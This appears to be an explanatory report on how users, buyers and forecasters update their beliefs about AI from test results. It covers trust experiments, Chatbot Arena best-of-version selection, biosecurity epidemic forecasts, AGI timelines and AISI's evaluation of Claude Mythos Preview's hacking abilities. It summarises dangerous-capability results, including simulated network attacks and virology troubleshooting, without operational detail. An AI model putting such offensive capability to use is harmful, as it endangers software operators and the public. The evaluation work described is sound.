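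In 2026, how hard a task is for people can still be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. The gap between the two can also change quickly. A user who had correctly learned in May that models were bad at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people can solve, would have been badly wrong about GPT-6 Astra four months later. The experiments described here kept the AI's accuracy fixed within each task, so they don't show how quickly people notice that a model has improved.

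METR thinks that AI probably speeds programmers up more now than in early 2025, so the slowdown is unlikely to apply to current tools. No one knows whether people still overestimate the benefit by as much. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared people's estimates of their productivity with experimental results for the same group.

Users may also find it harder to learn where better models fail, because when errors are rare, a small number of trials can easily include none. Participants in the experiment on grammar, travel and images saw the correct answer after every trial, but people who use AI for real work usually don't, so they may not notice an error when one occurs.

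## Do published results change what users, buyers and forecasters believe?

Many people learn about a model from tests that someone else ran. A user may see a stated accuracy before trying a system, a buyer may compare scores before paying for one, and a forecaster may use today's scores to predict what later models will do. The clearest causal evidence comes from experiments on users, because researchers can show people different numbers and keep everything else the same.

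### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked 1,994 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants guessed whether one person wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their guess. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier speed daters. They had actually built four models with those accuracies, and all four made the same predictions for the 40 dates.

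Participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its prediction more often than those who were told 60%, 70% or nothing. After making predictions about 20 dates, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which the researchers had fixed at 80%. The stated accuracy then explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from about 6%. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

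Participants who took the stated accuracy at face value shouldn't have discounted it so much. The 90% figure came from 500 earlier daters, and a model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 right. But participants had a good reason to rely more on the results they had seen, since a model can do worse on new cases than on the ones its developers tested.

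In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 11 or 20 of the first 20 dates right. After a perfect score, people who had been told the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had been told 60%. After a score of 11, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. That seems sensible, because a model with 90% accuracy would score 11 or lower less than once in 10,000 times. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this larger gap affected how much people followed the model even after a score of 11.

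Another experiment suggests that people may respond to the presence of a number as well as its size. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people trusted a model for detecting deception more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, which a coin toss would achieve on a yes-or-no question. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency. Yin and colleagues didn't find this pattern. In their study, people who heard 60% behaved much like people who heard no figure.

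More trust doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. According to *Misplaced Trust* (2020), nobody had yet shown conclusively whether information about a model's performance helps people use it appropriately, or which people it helps.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to system cards. Yin and colleagues showed the same percentage beside every prediction, while a system card contains many results with qualifications attached. Safety claims may also influence users for longer than accuracy claims, because users can check a model's accuracy by watching it work, but most will never see a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses.

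### Ruling models out

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but few thought a score showed whether a model was good enough to use. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it adopted. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But a software developer had never seen anyone launch or cancel a product because of a benchmark.

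Buyers have reason to give a low score more weight than a high one if the benchmark is easier than the job. Suppose that 95% of the models that could do a firm's work would pass a benchmark, and so would half of the models that couldn't. A buyer who starts out 50% confident that a model can do the work should end up 9% confident if the model fails, but only 66% confident if it passes. Developers use the same reasoning when they try to rule out a dangerous capability with an easy task.

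Researchers had less need to ask whether a model was good enough. One said a paper wouldn't get published unless its method beat the benchmark, so a higher score counted as a success. People in product and policy jobs had to consider what would happen when somebody used the model.

Several interviewees built their own tests because the public ones didn't match their work. One who studied medical uses found that scores on multiple-choice questions poorly predicted performance in a clinic. Another worked on safety features and needed to know whether a model followed his company's policy, which no public benchmark covers. One company's chief technology officer used no automated tests because the improvements he cared about were too subtle, so people examined the outputs instead. Public benchmarks worked better for speech recognition, where the usual score, the share of words a system gets wrong,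 is close to what users care about.

One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. On that view, a score is better for comparing versions of one model than for choosing between companies, which is what buyers usually want to do.

Hardy and colleagues interviewed a small group, recruited partly through personal contacts, and recorded what people said they did. A buyer could be more impressed by a high score than they would admit. The interviews took place in September 2024, before benchmarks of long, realistic tasks became common.

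### The best of 27 versions

Public rankings make it easy to compare companies' models, but companies can influence the rankings by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and how strong its opponents were. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

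*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and could then publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, because every score includes some luck and the highest probably includes more good luck than most. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them.

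Arena's *Our response* argues that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is right, since two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. If it submitted 27 identical copies of a model and each score were as imprecise as these two, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

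The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a win rate from 50% to 51.6%. It also argued that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. If the chosen version receives three times as many votes after release as before, and the site counts all votes equally, the gain from luck falls to a quarter.

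New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of having several different versions to choose from. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena considers it good that companies can find their best model this way, which is reasonable if buyers want the same things as the site's voters. But a company that submits only one version may still rank lower than a rival whose models are worse on average. Arena says every company may submit as many versions as the site has room for, while Singh and colleagues suspect that only some companies knew this.

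The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies ignored the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well a company is building useful models. Without them, readers have the same problem as when a tester runs 20 checks and reports only the one that raised an alarm.

Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the luck from those scores. Readers still wouldn't know what the discarded versions scored, and the rule wouldn't apply to a company that tested exactly 10.

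### Forecasting an epidemic

Forecasters give probabilities, so a change in their beliefs is easier to measure than a change in a buyer's. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again, assuming that AI models had achieved particular test results.

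The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach this level until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it. In *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

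Participants also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

These figures show what people said they would believe after a result, which may differ from what they believe when it arrives. The group's answers implied that it should raise its estimate about fivefold on learning of o3's result. A later survey gives some reason to doubt that people do this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters some time after August 2025, when o3 had already met the milestone. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%,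 even though the question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks. The comparison is rough because the two surveys recruited different groups. One possible explanation is that a hypothetical test result seems more alarming than a real one that comes without visible change in the world.

Parry and colleagues also measured how forecasters responded to a real result. In the trial of 153 novices, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to laboratory work. Beforehand, the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the three main tasks with only the internet and 27% with a model as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists overestimated the most, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

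Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, because the percentages mean that roughly five people succeeded without a model and four with one. That is enough to reject the expected 27% but not a modest benefit. The trial also used models from 2025, while the forecast was for 2028.

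The forecasters' estimates were also closer together in the second survey. But by then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, and three months of other news had passed. Without a comparison group that didn't see the trial result, nobody can tell how much of either change the result caused.

### Changing the date

Forecasts of AI progress have changed too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in the summer of 2025 with their forecasts nine months later. They rated AI's expected effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the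 superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual forecasts often changed more, but the increases and decreases partly cancelled out. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much.

Respondents to the same survey estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical job, at a limited cost. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it happens before 2100. The question was new, so the answers don't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

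Within three weeks of the survey opening, a test result came close to one of the forecasts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the best time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The survey doesn't show which evidence changed people's minds, but some forecasters explain in detail why they revised their forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI counts as an automated coder when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

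They gave several reasons. METR had published a revised series of time horizons with a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. They also mentioned the rapid growth of Claude Code's revenue and, with less weight, the views of AI company researchers who expected automation even sooner.

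In a simple extrapolation, going from 1.5 hours to three years of full-time work takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year of work shortens the forecast by only about six more months. The project's model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's date moved by about 18 months in total. But a small correction to a trend can change a forecast a great deal, even when the new estimates for individual models mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, as they did in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

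Kokotajlo may have counted some of the evidence twice. Opus 4.6 helped establish the faster trend and was also his reason for lowering the requirement. The second adjustment is legitimate if the model impressed him in ways that METR's tasks don't capture, but it counts the same evidence again if he was reacting to the coding ability that the model's time horizon already measures.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how a forecaster similarly changed their mind about software engineering. Two models had exceeded the forecaster's expectations, but this was weak evidence for updating because some models will always do better than expected. When the next model, Opus 4.6, also exceeded them, chance became a less convincing explanation.

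The AI Futures forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward in early 2026. Their next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought the dates forward again, but only slightly.

### Does it matter who ran the test?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous enough to start a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating. Developers can benefit from exaggerating a danger as well as from playing it down, since a dangerous model also sounds powerful.

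Suppose a reader thinks that a developer would announce a major advance in 90% of cases where there was one and 45% of cases where there wasn't. The announcement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise the reader's belief in the advance from 50% to 67%. If an outside tester would report a major advance in 80% of true cases and 8% of false ones, its report should then raise that belief from 67% to 95%. The second update is valid only if the tester's conclusion doesn't depend on the developer's.

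AISI met this condition fairly well. Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview, but AISI used its own tests. It had been running cyber evaluations since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could do before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

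These results support Anthropic's claim of a large improvement, but they don't show how dangerous the model would be to important software in use. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't tell whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first, so AISI didn't treat the failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

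In May, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. The earlier version completed the company network in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the increase to six could be luck. The first successes on the industrial simulation are better evidence of progress.

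The argument over Mythos Preview continued after AISI's April evaluation. In June, Epoch AI was still weighing the evidence, including the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional, but both models could still be dangerous. AISI couldn't have settled the comparison in April because the newest OpenAI model in its published network results was GPT-5.4.

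AISI tested only the model, so its evaluation doesn't show how many people found Anthropic's claim more credible afterwards. To measure that, researchers could show people the same result, tell a random half that it came from the developer and the rest that it came from an outside tester, and compare how much each group's beliefs changed.
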